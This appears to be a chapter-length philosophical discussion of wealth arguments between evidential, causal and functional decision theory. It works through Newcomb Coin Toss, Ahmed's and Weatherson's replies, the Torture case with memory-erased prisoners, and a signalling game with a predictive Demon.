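The commenter, who was defending EDT, replied that this lumps together three situations, and that FDT doesn't come out ahead in any of them. In one, the agent sees $1, and a follower of EDT does better by taking it. In another, she sees $100, and followers of both theories take it. In the third, she hasn't looked yet and can still bind or modify herself, so a follower of EDT will commit herself to leaving $1 and will average $99 too.

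One point in favor of this rule is that it excludes every comparison between different rows of the table. An agent's options are part of her decision problem, so a woman with a blindfold and a woman without one face different problems. But if we compare people only after they have seen the money, we miss that one group usually sees more of it. Ninety-nine in a hundred followers of EDT see $1, while only one in a hundred followers of FDT does. Another participant compared this approach to preferring a die that wins only on a 6 to one that wins on anything from 1 to 5, because the first die does better when a 6 comes up.

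The defender of EDT isn't consistent about this either. He counts the $99 in the third situation as a success for EDT, but that figure is an average over people who will see $1 and people who will see $100. If such an average is a fair measure when the agent can commit herself, it seems it should also be fair when she can't.

His opponent therefore added a fourth situation, in which the agent hasn't looked and has no way to commit herself. Both agents have the same information and the same options, and FDT wins by $99 to $1.99. The defender of EDT replied that nobody could run FDT on a real computer without some form of self-modification or binding commitment, so the follower of FDT has a tool that her rival lacks. But a program that reliably follows EDT is also built to follow its rule, so if being built to follow a theory counts as a commitment device, both agents have one. Either program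 can leave the $1 where it is, though only FDT recommends doing so.

His argument was stronger for a fifth situation, in which the agent learns the rules only after she has seen the money. Before that, she has no reason to expect this game over countless others, including games whose predictors punish people for following FDT. Both sides eventually agreed that an EDT follower who could permanently adopt FDT's policy would in effect become an FDT follower. They still disagreed about whether she would benefit from doing so. That depends on which predictors she is likely to meet, and neither side had figures on this.

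## Newcomb Coin Toss: a test meant to give both theories equal chances

Causal theorists excuse their losses in Newcomb's problem by pointing out that the predictor puts more money in front of one-boxers. A test that meets this complaint needs a game in which the predictor has no influence over the money, but followers of the two theories still end up with different amounts. In *Evidence and choice*, an MIT doctoral dissertation, Wells (2017) introduced a problem in which followers of EDT predictably end up poorer than followers of CDT. The published version of the argument uses Newcomb Coin Toss. This game adds a predictor to Coin Toss, in which Dudley kept paying $3,000 for a box he could have had for nothing.

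### The coin, the predictor and the light

The game has five steps:

1. A distributor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he puts a $6,000 cheque in a box. If it lands tails, he puts in a $4,000 invoice.
2. A predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy the box.
3. The predictor turns a light on or off, following a rule that depends on both the forecast and what is in the box.
4. The agent either looks at the light for free or pays $2,000 to choose without seeing it.
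5. The agent either buys the box for $3,000 or takes it for nothing.

The rule for the light is:

| Forecast | Box holds the cheque | Box holds the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| She will take it for free | Light on | A second fair coin decides |
| She will buy it | A second fair coin decides | Light off |

Buying gets the agent nothing she wouldn't get for free. The first coin toss also determines what is in the box before the predictor arrives, so everyone has a 50% chance of the cheque, whatever their theory or choice.

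The light is a clue to what is in the box, and a better clue for someone who knows what the predictor expected. If the light is on and the predictor expected her to buy, the box must hold the cheque, because the light would be off if the box held an invoice. If the light is off and the predictor expected her to take the box for free, the box must hold the invoice.

### Why a follower of EDT would buy the box

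Wells first assumes that the predictor is perfect. Suppose that 400 people buy the box and another 400 take it for free. Half of each group get the cheque. The light then divides them as follows:

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| 400 who buy | 100 cheques, no invoices: average gain of $3,000 | 100 cheques, 200 invoices: average loss of $3,667 |
| 400 who take it for free | 200 cheques, 100 invoices: average gain of $2,667 | No cheques, 100 invoices: average loss of $4,000 |

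A follower of EDT buys whether the light is on or off. She compares the figures in the first column if it is on and those in the second if it is off, and in both cases buying is worth $333 more to her. Her purchase is evidence of what the predictor forecast, and the forecast and the light together are evidence of what is in the box, though she doesn't think that her $3,000 will put a cheque there.

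Yet the 400 buyers lose $2,000 each on average, while the others gain $1,000. Buyers do better under either light but worse overall, because they see the light on in only a quarter of their rounds and the others see it on in three-quarters of theirs:

Buy: 1/4 × $3,000 − 3/4 × $3,667 = a loss of $2,000

Take it for free: 3/4 × $2,667 − 1/4 × $4,000 = a gain of $1,000

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Before she sees the light, a follower of EDT uses the overall averages and hopes that she will take the box for free. After she sees it, she uses only one column and buys.

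If she is reflective, she can work this out before she looks. Looking will lead her to buy, so it is worth −$2,000 to her. If she pays the fee, she will learn nothing that could change her mind and will take the box for free, so paying is worth $1,000 − $2,000 = −$1,000. She therefore pays the fee, because it leaves her with the smaller expected loss.

A follower of CDT has some credence x that the cheque is in the box, and uses it for both options:

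Buy: x × $3,000 − (1 − x) × $7,000 = $10,000x − $7,000

Take it for free: x × $6,000 − (1 − x) × $4,000 = $10,000x − $4,000

Taking the box for free is worth $3,000 more at every x. The light can change x but not her choice, so she has no reason to pay the fee.

Both agents therefore end up taking the box for free, but the follower of EDT has paid $2,000 first. The follower of EDT gains $4,000 half the time and loses $6,000 the other half, an average loss of $1,000. The follower of CDT gains $6,000 half the time and loses $4,000 the other half, an average gain of $1,000. For the same toss of the first coin, the follower of EDT always ends up $2,000 poorer than the follower of CDT. A follower of FDT would do as well as the follower of CDT. No rule for responding to the light can affect the coin, so the best rule is never to pay for anything.

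### The price of not looking

The size of the gap depends on the fee. Wells uses only a $2,000 fee, but the reasoning is the same for any fee f. A follower of EDT values paying at $1,000 − f and looking at −$2,000, so she pays any fee below $3,000.

| Fee for not seeing the light | What a follower of EDT does | Her average | Average under CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Avoids the light | $1,000 | $1,000 |
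| $500 | Pays | $500 | $1,000 |
| $2,000 | Pays | −$1,000 | $1,000 |
| $2,999 | Pays | −$1,999 | $1,000 |
| Over $3,000 | Looks, then buys the box | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

A free blindfold would close the gap completely, as would a free device that committed her to taking the box for nothing. But with no way to avoid the light, she would look, buy the box and lose $2,000 on average, which would leave her $3,000 behind the follower of CDT instead of $2,000. So she doesn't fall behind simply because Wells has overcharged her for a tool, which would have made the case another example of an organiser choosing the winner.

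When both agents have the same tools on the same terms, followers of EDT always tie or lose in Newcomb Coin Toss, whereas in Transparent Newcomb they always tied or won. The fee for not looking also buys much less. In Viewcomb, someone who pays it usually finds a million dollars, but in Newcomb Coin Toss the cheque is there half the time whether she pays or not, so the fee only protects her from wasting $3,000.

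### When a follower of EDT would not buy

Wells says the predictor needn't be perfect, and repeats the calculation for one that is 99% reliable. With the light on, buying is then worth about $2,900 under EDT, and taking the box for free is worth about $2,700. With the light off, the figures are about −$3,700 and −$3,900, so the EDT agent still buys in both cases.

The predictor does have to be very good, however. The cheque is worth $10,000 more than the invoice. Under EDT, the $3,000 purchase is therefore worthwhile only if the cheque is at least 30 percentage points likelier, given what the light shows, on the supposition that she buys. If the predictor is right with probability r, the difference is the same whether the light is on or off:

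(2r − 1) / ((1 + 2r) × (3 − 2r))

| Reliability | How much likelier the cheque is if she buys | Value of buying over not buying |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33.3 points | $333 |
| 99% | 32.2 points | $224 |
| 96.8% | 30 points | About zero |
| 90% | 23.8 points | −$619 |

With a 90% reliable predictor, a follower of EDT would look at the light, take the box for free and earn the same $1,000 as everyone else. In Newcomb's problem, EDT favours taking only one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. So the case against EDT requires a far more reliable predictor than the case against CDT.

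This is a weak defence, because anyone running the game can lower the price of the box. At $2,000, a follower of EDT would buy after looking even with a 90% reliable predictor, and would pay any fee below $2,000 to avoid looking, so the gap is smaller but still there.

A defender of EDT could also use the tickle defence. If the agent has already inferred from her own leaning what the predictor probably forecast, paying $3,000 for the box gives her no further evidence that the cheque is in it, so she keeps her money. An agent who expected to notice her leaning would have no reason to pay the fee either.

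Isaacs and Levinstein think it is unclear whether the tickle defence works in either Newcomb Coin Toss or Newcomb's problem. But an evidential theorist can't reasonably use it in only one of them. If it saves her $2,000 in Newcomb Coin Toss, it also leads her to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and lose the million that the original taunt was about.

### "Why ya poor?"

Wells bases a new wealth argument on Newcomb Coin Toss, where reflective followers of CDT are richer, on average, than reflective followers of EDT. Wells argues that the best explanation is that CDT gives rational advice in this case and EDT doesn't. One-boxers in Newcomb's problem have better boxes, but here a fair coin determined the contents of every box, so the richer group's boxes are no better. Both groups end up taking the box for free, so they also see the light on, or would have seen it on, equally often.

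Wells compares what the losers in each problem have reason to envy. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem may wish she were a one-boxer, but only as a green-eyed player of Bluecomb may wish for blue eyes. She wishes it because she wants the predictor's favour, not because she admires the choice to one-box. In Newcomb Coin Toss, neither player is favoured, so the follower of EDT envies the follower of CDT for her decisions.

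Wells presents the game as the kind of case that Lewis tried and failed to find in 1981, and suggests that causal theorists can now answer the old taunt with "when it's fair, why ya poor?" Wells acknowledges that the game doesn't refute Lewis's exact claim, which was about games that richly reward one option in advance, because Newcomb Coin Toss doesn't reward either option in advance.

### Ahmed's reply

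Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere*, makes three claims in defence of EDT:

- Wells has not presented a decision problem in which followers of EDT end up poorer despite having the same opportunities.
- The example can yield four different decision problems, and in each of them followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT.
- In another case, followers of CDT have the same opportunities as followers of EDT but end up worse off.

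The second claim is more modest than it may sound. Ahmed adds that followers of EDT typically have *better* opportunities for money in the four problems. Where they do, a causal theorist can give the usual excuse that followers of CDT had worse opportunities, and the EDT followers' winnings are no evidence for EDT. The four problems are useful to Ahmed mainly because EDT doesn't lose in any of them.

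As Weatherson explains the complaint behind the reply, when the two agents decide about the fee, one knows that she will use EDT later and the other knows that she will use CDT. They therefore have different evidence about what will happen after they look, and this evidence bears on whether they should pay. Isaacs and Levinstein accept the point, although they are critics of EDT. They say that Wells's agents face different decision problems because they have different credences about their own later choices.

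One can test the complaint by separating the theory an agent follows when she decides about the fee from the theory she expects to follow afterwards. With a $2,000 fee, the values are:

| | Expects to follow EDT after looking | Expects to follow CDT after looking |
|---|---|---|
| **Follows EDT now** | Look: −$2,000. Pay: −$1,000. She pays. | Look: $1,000. Pay: −$1,000. She looks. |
| **Follows CDT now** | Look: −$2,000. Pay: −$1,000. She pays. | Look: $1,000. Pay: −$1,000. She looks. |

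The two rows are identical because neither looking nor paying is evidence about the first coin, so EDT and CDT give the same figures as long as the agent's expectations are the same. Weatherson mentions the lower-left case, in which a CDT follower who thinks she is about to become an EDT follower also pays the fee.

So the two theories don't disagree about the fee. Suppose a man pays for a sandwich before he goes into the supermarket because he knows he buys far too much food when he shops hungry. His friend shops the same way hungry or full, so he skips the sandwich and saves the money. Both men are right about the sandwich, and if the first man has a fault, it is in how he shops.

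The complaint holds even by Wells's own standard of fairness, which requires that the agents' circumstances not differ systematically. An agent's circumstance includes what each of her present acts would lead to, and when she is deciding about the fee, those acts are looking and paying. If the coin has landed heads, looking will bring the follower of CDT $6,000 but the follower of EDT only $3,000, because she will then buy the box. Wells denies that she has the option now of looking and then taking the box for free, since she doubts that she would carry out that plan. On that view, when she decides about the fee, she has no more control over her later purchase than over the coin.

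Wells could reply that the purchase, unlike the coin toss, isn't a matter of luck. The follower of EDT expects to buy the box only because EDT will recommend it, and a theory's own future advice shouldn't count as a misfortune for its followers. This seems right as far as it goes, but it means that any fault lies in EDT's advice after the agent has seen the light, and that the fee only measures how much she would pay to escape that advice.

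### Giving both agents the same expectations

If the contest is unfair because the agents have different expectations, we could try giving them the same ones. Suppose each agent has credence q that she will follow EDT after looking, and credence 1 − q that she will follow CDT. Looking is then worth $1,000 − $3,000q to both, and paying the $2,000 fee is worth −$1,000. Both therefore pay if q is above two-thirds and look if it is below.

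If they both pay, each loses $1,000 on average. If they both look, the follower of CDT takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average, while the follower of EDT buys it and loses $2,000. So when q is low, equal expectations widen the gap to $3,000.

An evidential theorist can fairly reply that the agent who loses $2,000 was too confident that she would take the box for free, and that no decision theory can protect people from being wrong about themselves. If she had known herself better, she would have paid the fee and lost only $1,000. But if the agents have the same expectations, they can both be right only if they will do the same thing after looking, so one of them would have to abandon her theory halfway through the game. They would then tie, and the tie wouldn't show which theory gives better advice after looking.

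The two agents therefore can't have the same expectations if both know themselves and stick to their theories, although one would like the comparison to meet all three conditions.

### Weatherson's rejoinder

Weatherson doubts that Ahmed is entitled to object to different expectations, because one-boxers and two-boxers also have different credences about what is in the opaque box. If such differences make a comparison unfair, the original wealth argument against CDT fails along with Wells's argument.

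This is a strong reply to anyone who insists that the agents must share *all* their credences. But an evidential theorist can require only that the agents' conditional probabilities match, and Gallow's one-boxer, Erica, relies on this weaker requirement later in her conversation.

Ahmed could use the agents' conditional probabilities to distinguish Newcomb's problem from Newcomb Coin Toss. One-boxers and two-boxers agree on these probabilities in Newcomb's problem, but followers of EDT and CDT disagree on them at the first choice in Newcomb Coin Toss. Given that she looks, a follower of EDT has no chance of ending up $6,000 richer, while a follower of CDT has a 50% chance.

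A causal theorist may again object that conditional probabilities matter only to EDT, but here Ahmed can make the same point without them. Players of Newcomb's problem agree that EDT recommends taking one box and that CDT values taking both at $1,000 more. They disagree only about which theory to follow, so a one-boxer who adopted CDT just before choosing would change her choice. In Newcomb Coin Toss, however, both theories recommend that the first agent pay the fee and that the second look. If the first agent switched to CDT for that decision alone, while expecting to follow EDT later, she would still pay.

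Ahmed can therefore reject Wells's comparison without rejecting the original one, provided he drops the demand for identical credences. This doesn't show that the original comparison is fair. Schwarz and Wells object that its boxes have different contents, and agreement about what the theories recommend doesn't answer that objection.

Weatherson's rejoinder also suits his own aims better than Wells's. Weatherson would like to see all wealth arguments between EDT and CDT abandoned, so he would be satisfied if the old argument and the new one failed together. He takes Wells to be assuming only for the sake of argument that such arguments work, but Wells says that the new argument is sound and gives up EDT because of it.

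### Two choices or one game

The theories agree about the fee but disagree about the second choice, which the agents make after seeing the light. The second choice is not a fair test, though, because the coin no longer guarantees equal chances among people who see the same light. In the table of 800 players, all 100 buyers who see the light on have a cheque in the box, compared with 200 of the 300 non-buyers who see it on.

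The old dispute about how to compare people then returns. If we compare people with the same information, as Ahmed recommends, the buyers come out ahead by $333 under either light. If we hold the contents of the box fixed, as Schwarz recommends, the people who take it for free come out ahead by $3,000. The second choice is a kind of Newcomb problem in which the predictor's forecast affects the light instead of the money.

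Wells's comparison gives both theories equal chances and has them disagree only if the game is judged as a whole. Two people start the game before either has seen or done anything, and one follows CDT throughout while the other follows EDT. They face the same rules, the same prices and the same fair coin, and the follower of EDT leaves with less. Defenders of FDT should accept this comparison because they group people by the general type of situation they enter. A causal theorist can accept it too, since the coin distributes the cheques evenly. In Newcomb's problem, each side could win by choosing its own standard, but here EDT's defenders need theirs just to avoid losing.

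Defenders of EDT can reasonably ask why a decision theory should be judged by how its followers do over a whole game. EDT and CDT are theories of what to do in a single decision problem, and the follower of EDT faces two of these. In each, she takes the option that she then expects to be best. Her poor result over the two together shows that her later choices conflict with her earlier wishes. If this conflict is enough to reject a theory, it is enough to reject any theory whose followers would pay to restrain themselves.

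### The same test turned on CDT

Followers of CDT also pay to restrain themselves. In the original Newcomb's problem, as before, a follower of CDT who pays $300,000 for an early commitment to one-boxing averages $600,000, while the follower of EDT has no need of it and averages $900,000. Set beside Newcomb Coin Toss, the result looks like this:

| | Newcomb Coin Toss | Newcomb's problem with an early commitment |
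|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The follower of EDT | The follower of CDT |
| What she is guarding against | Buying the box after seeing the light | Taking both boxes after the prediction |
| What both agents finally do | Take the box for free | Take one box |
| How often each finds the prize | Half the time | Nine times in ten |
| Who ends up poorer | The follower of EDT, by $2,000 | The follower of CDT, by $300,000 |

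The causal theorist can't use her usual excuse here, because both agents find the million equally often. The boxes also hadn't been filled when the agents decided whether to pay. As before, the agents' expectations about which theory they will follow later explain the payment. On both theories, the commitment is worth $600,000 at that point, while going without it is worth $101,000 to someone who expects to follow CDT later and $900,000 to someone who expects to follow EDT. This comparison seems to count against CDT if Wells's counts against EDT.

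Wells has a principle that would block it. Discussing Viewcomb, Wells suggests that average wealth shows nothing about rationality when the game puts one of the decisions at a disadvantage. Newcomb's predictor puts two-boxing at a disadvantage, whereas the coin toss in Newcomb Coin Toss is independent of what anyone does. But the principle is awkward for a causal theorist before the prediction is made. At that point, an empty box is something she would help to cause by remaining free to take both, and CDT normally counts an act's bad effects against it. She accepts this herself when she pays $300,000 to prevent them.

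Ahmed's third claim, that followers of CDT can do worse with the same opportunities, is therefore plausible on at least one understanding of opportunity. It would be harder to establish with a single choice. If everyone meets each circumstance equally often, and as often as followers of CDT expect, the option with the highest CDT value also pays best on average. To show that followers of CDT do worse under those conditions, a critic needs a game with more than one step, in which they can foresee a later choice of their own that they would pay to prevent.

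## Two later tests: the Torture case and a signalling game

Ahmed objected to Newcomb Coin Toss because its two players expected to make different choices later. Two papers from 2024 describe cases meant to avoid this objection. In both, followers of EDT and of a rival theory disagree about a single choice, not about a fee that one of them pays to prevent a later choice.

### A prisoner and a red light

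In the Torture case, from Isaacs and Levinstein, kidnappers toss a fair coin in private. If it lands heads, they will eventually let their prisoner, John, go unharmed. If it lands tails, they will torture him. First, though, they put him in a cell for two rounds of the following:

1. A light flashes. If the coin landed tails, the light is 90% likely to be red and otherwise green. If it landed heads, the light is 90% likely to be green and otherwise red.
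2. If the light is green, John has nothing to decide. If it is red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that the light will certainly be red in any later round.
3. The kidnappers erase John's memory of the round.

Paying in the second round has no effect, since no round follows it. John knows all this and is certain that he makes the same choice whenever he sees red. He cares a little about money and much more about avoiding torture. He now sees a red light.

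According to both CDT and FDT, he should keep his dollar, because nothing he decides can affect how the coin landed. According to EDT, he should pay. If he is someone who doesn't pay, the light is a genuine signal and he should be 90% confident that the coin landed tails. If he is someone who pays, the two lights must be either red and red or green and red. With two reds, the second light was rigged and provides no evidence, so the chance of torture is 90%. With a green and a red, the two signals cancel out and the chance is 50%. He doesn't know which of these sequences he is in, so his credence in torture should be between 50% and 90%, which makes paying evidence that he is less likely to be tortured.

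### Not knowing which round it is

This reasoning depends on how John should treat his uncertainty about which round he is in. Philosophers use the term "self-locating beliefs" for beliefs about who you are or what time it is, and have argued about them mostly through the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" say one-half, because she always knew that she would wake at least once. "Thirders" say one-third, because tails leads to twice as many awakenings.

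Isaacs and Levinstein concede that the Relevance Limiting Thesis would rescue EDT. Under this thesis, learning where one is in the world should not change one's credences about what the world is like. John then learns from the red light only that he sees red at least once. He can pay only after he has already seen red, so being a payer changes neither the probability that he sees red at least once (0.59) nor the probability that he does so and the coin landed tails (0.495). His credence in torture is therefore 0.495 / 0.59, or about 84%, whether or not he pays, so EDT recommends keeping the dollar.

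Most philosophers who work on the problem reject the thesis, and it has strange results. Suppose the kidnappers replace each green flash with the sequence green, green, red, and each red flash with green, red, red. John is now sure to see both colours at some point, so under the thesis no flash gives him any evidence about the coin. Yet seeing red still looks like some evidence of tails.

### Bright and dim lights

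Isaacs and Levinstein also give a version of the case in which the thesis makes no difference, borrowing a trick from the philosopher Michael Titelbaum. A second fair coin determines whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the reverse, so John can no longer have the same experience twice. If he sees a dim red light, he can rule out every circumstance in which he never sees one, and all the major views of self-locating belief agree that he should simply rescale his other credences.

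Suppose that 400 prisoners always pay when they see red and another 400 never do. In each group, the two coins produce each of their four combinations 100 times. The number of prisoners who see a dim red light is then:

| | Payers | Non-payers |
|---|---|---|
| Tails, dim light comes first | 90 | 90 |
| Tails, dim light comes second | 99 | 90 |
| Heads, dim light comes first | 10 | 10 |
| Heads, dim light comes second | 19 | 10 |
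| Total | 218 | 200 |

The 99 are made up of 90 payers who saw a bright red light, paid, and so were certain to see red again, and 9 of the 10 who first saw green. The 19 are made up in the same way, from 10 who rigged the device and 9 who didn't. John's credence in torture when he sees a dim red light is:

If he pays: (90 + 99) / 218 = 0.867

If he doesn't pay: (90 + 90) / 200 = 0.9

The difference is only 3.3 percentage points, but torture is bad enough for that to matter. Even if John allows for having to pay in both rounds, he should pay under EDT as long as he thinks torture is worse than losing about $61.

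All of the improvement comes from what John does when the light is bright. A prisoner who paid only at bright red lights would also have a credence of 0.867 on seeing a dim one, and would keep his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein say that John would rather pay at every red light than at only one kind, but that seems to be a slip. Their verdict doesn't depend on this claim, because they stipulate that he treats all red lights alike.

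The argument does need some link of this sort, however. So does the one in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015). A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent will accept one by one although together they guarantee her a loss. Conitzer's works against followers of EDT, whether they are halfers or thirders, but only if an agent's choice can be evidence about what she does when her information is different but "symmetric". An evidential theorist could escape both arguments by denying that choices can be evidence of this kind, but it is hard to see why John, who knows that brightness has nothing to do with the coin that matters, would pay at one brightness and not at the other.

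### What the dollar buys

Unlike the fee in Optional Newcomb, John's dollar doesn't protect him from a bad choice later. The only later choice he could face is whether to pay again, and rigging the light guarantees that he will face it.

If John is in the first round, the light is genuine and paying doesn't change what it indicates. If he is in the second, the rigging comes too late to have any effect, but his willingness to pay is evidence that he also paid in the first round and so may have rigged the light he now sees. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that warns people about their migraines a day ahead and, for an extra fee, also sends them false alarms. Buying the false alarms would be silly, since the headaches would be just as frequent, and even EDT wouldn't recommend it. But a customer who has just received a warning would be glad to learn that she had once bought them,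 because the warning might then be false. In John's case, EDT treats the same kind of good news as a reason to pay.

The kidnappers torture 200 of the 400 payers and 200 of the 400 non-payers, because only the coin decides who is tortured. The payers also lose an average of $1.09 each. Before the first light flashes, a follower of EDT can foresee this and would spend up to $1.09 to stop herself from paying later. Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that the wealth argument counts against EDT here, and that there is "no good sense in which" it outperforms CDT.

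That is a little hasty, because the payers do better by Ahmed's standard of equal information. Among prisoners who see a dim red light, the kidnappers torture about 87% of the payers and 90% of the non-payers.

But they do better only because paying changes who is in the group. A hospital could likewise lower its death rate by admitting people with colds. Paying adds 18 people to those who see a dim red light, and 9 of the 18 will go free. Only one in ten of the others will, so the added people improve the group's average without changing what happens to anyone.

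One-boxers in Newcomb's problem don't benefit from anything like this, since every player sees the same opaque box whatever she chooses. An evidential theorist could therefore amend Ahmed's standard to exclude groups whose membership depends on the choice. She would keep her argument against CDT but would still have to explain why John should pay, because the EDT formula relies on the comparison she has excluded.

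### Can EDT avoid paying?

One reply is to blame John's self-locating beliefs instead of EDT. The two can certainly combine badly, as *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows with a variant of Sleeping Beauty. Beauty chooses Left or Right each time she wakes. Left pays 5 if the coin landed heads, and Right pays 2 at each awakening if it landed tails. Before the experiment, a plan of choosing Left is worth 2.5 and a plan of choosing Right is worth 2. A thirder who follows EDT calculates differently when she wakes:

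Left: 1/3 × 5 = 1.67

Right: 2/3 × 2 × 2 = 2.67

She chooses Right because she counts the second awakening twice. It raises her credence in tails to two-thirds and also doubles her winnings, since she takes her present choice to show what she does on both days.

A halfer who follows EDT avoids this mistake. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends this pairing and argues that CDT is the wrong theory for Beauty. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) study a similar pairing, of EDT with a rule called generalised double halving, as one way to solve games in which a player forgets her earlier moves. A forum post, *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, defends the combinations that are more open to objection, and lists Dutch books and double-counting among the objections that others find decisive.

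None of this keeps John from losing his dollar in the version with bright and dim lights, because he has exactly two experiences however the coins land, and halfers and thirders disagree only when the number of experiences varies. Saying that a rational agent never loses her memory doesn't help either, because Isaacs and Levinstein can replace the two rounds with a pair of twins who are sure to choose alike.

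The tickle defence doesn't help either, because John's leaning towards paying is at best good evidence of what he did in the other round, whereas his actual choice is conclusive evidence of it.

A more promising reply requires a choice to be ratifiable. In Schwarz's version for CDT, an act is permissible only if it maximises expected utility conditional on being chosen. An evidential theorist can use a similar test. Suppose John has decided to pay. He already has whatever good news comes with being a payer, so he would do better to keep his dollar at the last moment. Paying therefore fails the test, and not paying passes it.

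Isaacs and Levinstein accept that this requirement would plausibly change EDT's verdict, but they are sceptical of it because it sometimes rules out every option. It would do so in the game with two doors, where the other door always looks better once the player has chosen. The requirement also creates a bigger problem for anyone who likes the original wealth argument. Someone who has decided to take one box in Newcomb's problem would likewise do better to grab both at the last moment, so an evidential theorist who saves John's dollar in this way gives up the million.

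### Coins and signals

The other 2024 case has no memory loss and no fee. Weatherson describes a game between Chooser, who may follow any theory, and Demon, who is extremely good at predicting her. Before the game, Demon predicts Chooser's whole plan, meaning what she will do if a fair coin lands heads and what she will do if it lands tails. The coin then lands, and only Chooser sees it. She announces "Up" or "Down", and Demon tries to guess how the coin landed. Demon cares only about guessing correctly. Chooser's payoffs, in units of utility, are:

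| Coin | Chooser announces | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

If the coin lands heads, Up pays at least 40 and Down pays nothing, so everyone announces Up, and Demon knows they will. The theories differ only when the coin lands tails.

Suppose Demon has predicted that Chooser will announce Up on tails as well. Demon then learns nothing from hearing "Up" and doesn't expect to hear "Down", so in either case it tosses a coin to make its guess. Chooser therefore averages 34 from Up (halfway between 40 and 28) and 22 from Down (halfway between 0 and 44). If Demon has instead predicted Down on tails, it will take "Up" to mean heads and "Down" to mean tails, so Chooser gets 40 from Up and 44 from Down.

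| If the coin lands tails | Demon predicted Up | Demon predicted Down |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser announces Up | 34 | 40 |
| Chooser announces Down | 22 | 44 |

A follower of EDT expects Demon to have predicted her correctly, so she compares 34 with 44 and announces Down. Demon can now tell from her announcements how the coin landed. She gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42.

Weatherson compares her with a follower of the version of CDT in Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*. In a choice between two options, this theory looks at how much each would add, which is the measure that Chloe, the two-boxer, reached at the end of her argument with Erica. If Chooser announces Up, Demon probably predicted it, and she gets 12 more than Down would have given her. If she announces Down, she gets 4 more than Up would have given her. So she announces Up however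 the coin lands, Demon has to guess at random, and her average is:

(40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127

| | Average on heads | Average on tails | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower of EDT | 40 | 44 | 42 |
| Follower of Gallow's theory | 220 | 34 | 127 |

The follower of EDT does better than the follower of CDT on tails, where they choose differently. She does worse on heads, even though they make the same choice, because she announces Down on tails and Demon can therefore infer heads from her "Up".

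### Which causal decision theory?

Causal theorists disagree about what to do when an agent's credences shift as she works out what she is about to choose. They all favour an act that is better whatever the predictor did, such as two-boxing. In Weatherson's game, each act is better if Demon predicted it, and he counts four approaches to cases like this:

| Causal theorists | What they recommend here | Announcement on tails |
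|---|---|---|
| Arntzenius, Gustafsson | Do as EDT says | Down |
| Wedgwood, Gallow, Podgorski, Barnett | Choose the act that adds more | Up |
| Spencer, Fusco | Either act is permissible | Up or Down |
| Joyce | It depends on what the agent first expects to do | Up or Down |

Under the standard CDT formula, the choice could depend on Chooser's initial expectations. If u is Chooser's credence that Demon predicted Up on tails, Up is worth 40 − 6u and Down is worth 44 − 22u, so Up is better when u is above one-quarter. Someone who starts above that figure will lean towards Up, become more confident that Demon predicted it, and lean further, while someone who starts below it will end up at Down. Two people could therefore use the same formula throughout and get different averages, 127 and 42.

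Gallow regards this dependence on the agent's predictions about herself as a defect of orthodox CDT, and presents the new theory as a revision. The revision also has drawbacks. It sometimes favours an act that the agent, once she has chosen it, will expect to do less good than the alternative. In some esoteric cases with more options, it even favours an act that does worse than another however the world turns out.

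So not every version of CDT beats EDT in Weatherson's game. Arntzenius's version ties with EDT at 42, and Joyce's could finish in either place.

### Changing a payoff that neither theory uses

Weatherson doesn't want anyone to adopt Gallow's theory because of the 127, since the same theory loses in Newcomb's problem. He thinks that wealth arguments prove too much, and to show this he replaces the payoff of 400 with a variable, x. As long as x is above zero, everyone still announces Up on heads. The payoffs on tails haven't changed, so nobody has a reason to choose differently there either. But the averages are now:

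EDT: (40 + 44) / 2 = 42

Gallow's theory: (40 + x + 40 + 28) / 4 = (108 + x) / 4

| Value of x | EDT | Gallow's theory |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 42 | 127 |
| 100 | 42 | 52 |
| 60 | 42 | 42 |
| 20 | 42 | 32 |

If x is below 60, the follower of EDT is richer. This ranking depends on x, which is available only on heads, even though the two theories give different recommendations only on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, followers of both theories evaluate the options by what can still happen, so x is irrelevant to their choice.

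Weatherson infers that average wealth measures which theory an agent would have done best to adopt before the game began. He thinks defenders of EDT cannot coherently use that measure, because under EDT, people should ignore such considerations when they choose. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, also argues that the wealth of EDT's followers in Newcomb problems doesn't vindicate the theory, because their success doesn't generalise.

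Weatherson leaves open whether defenders of theories that do look back to the start of the game may use wealth arguments. FDT is the obvious candidate. A follower of FDT would treat Demon's prediction as depending on her plan, so x would matter to her even after she had seen tails. She would announce Up on tails if x were above 60 and Down if it were below, and would never do worse than either of the others.

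A blindfold would help a follower of EDT just as much. Suppose that x is 400 and she can avoid seeing the coin, and that Demon's prediction takes this into account. She must then make the same announcement on heads and tails. Up is worth 127 to her and Down only 11, so she announces Up. Without the blindfold she would get 42, so she would give up as many as 85 units to have it. If x were below 60, she would leave it off and still get 42. With a free blindfold she would therefore tie with or beat the follower of Gallow's theory at every value of x, so even this game favours Gallow's theory only when no blindfold is available.

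### Are the players equal this time?

In both cases, the players have the same options at the same price. In Torture, they also have the same evidence and agree on the probability of torture given each choice. If they know their own theories, their overall credences in torture differ, but this is no more objectionable than the difference between one-boxers' and two-boxers' credences about the million. Anyone who accepts the comparison in Newcomb's problem therefore has to accept it in Torture. An EDT follower who switched to CDT for this one choice would keep her dollar, whereas in Newcomb Coin Toss she would still have paid the fee.

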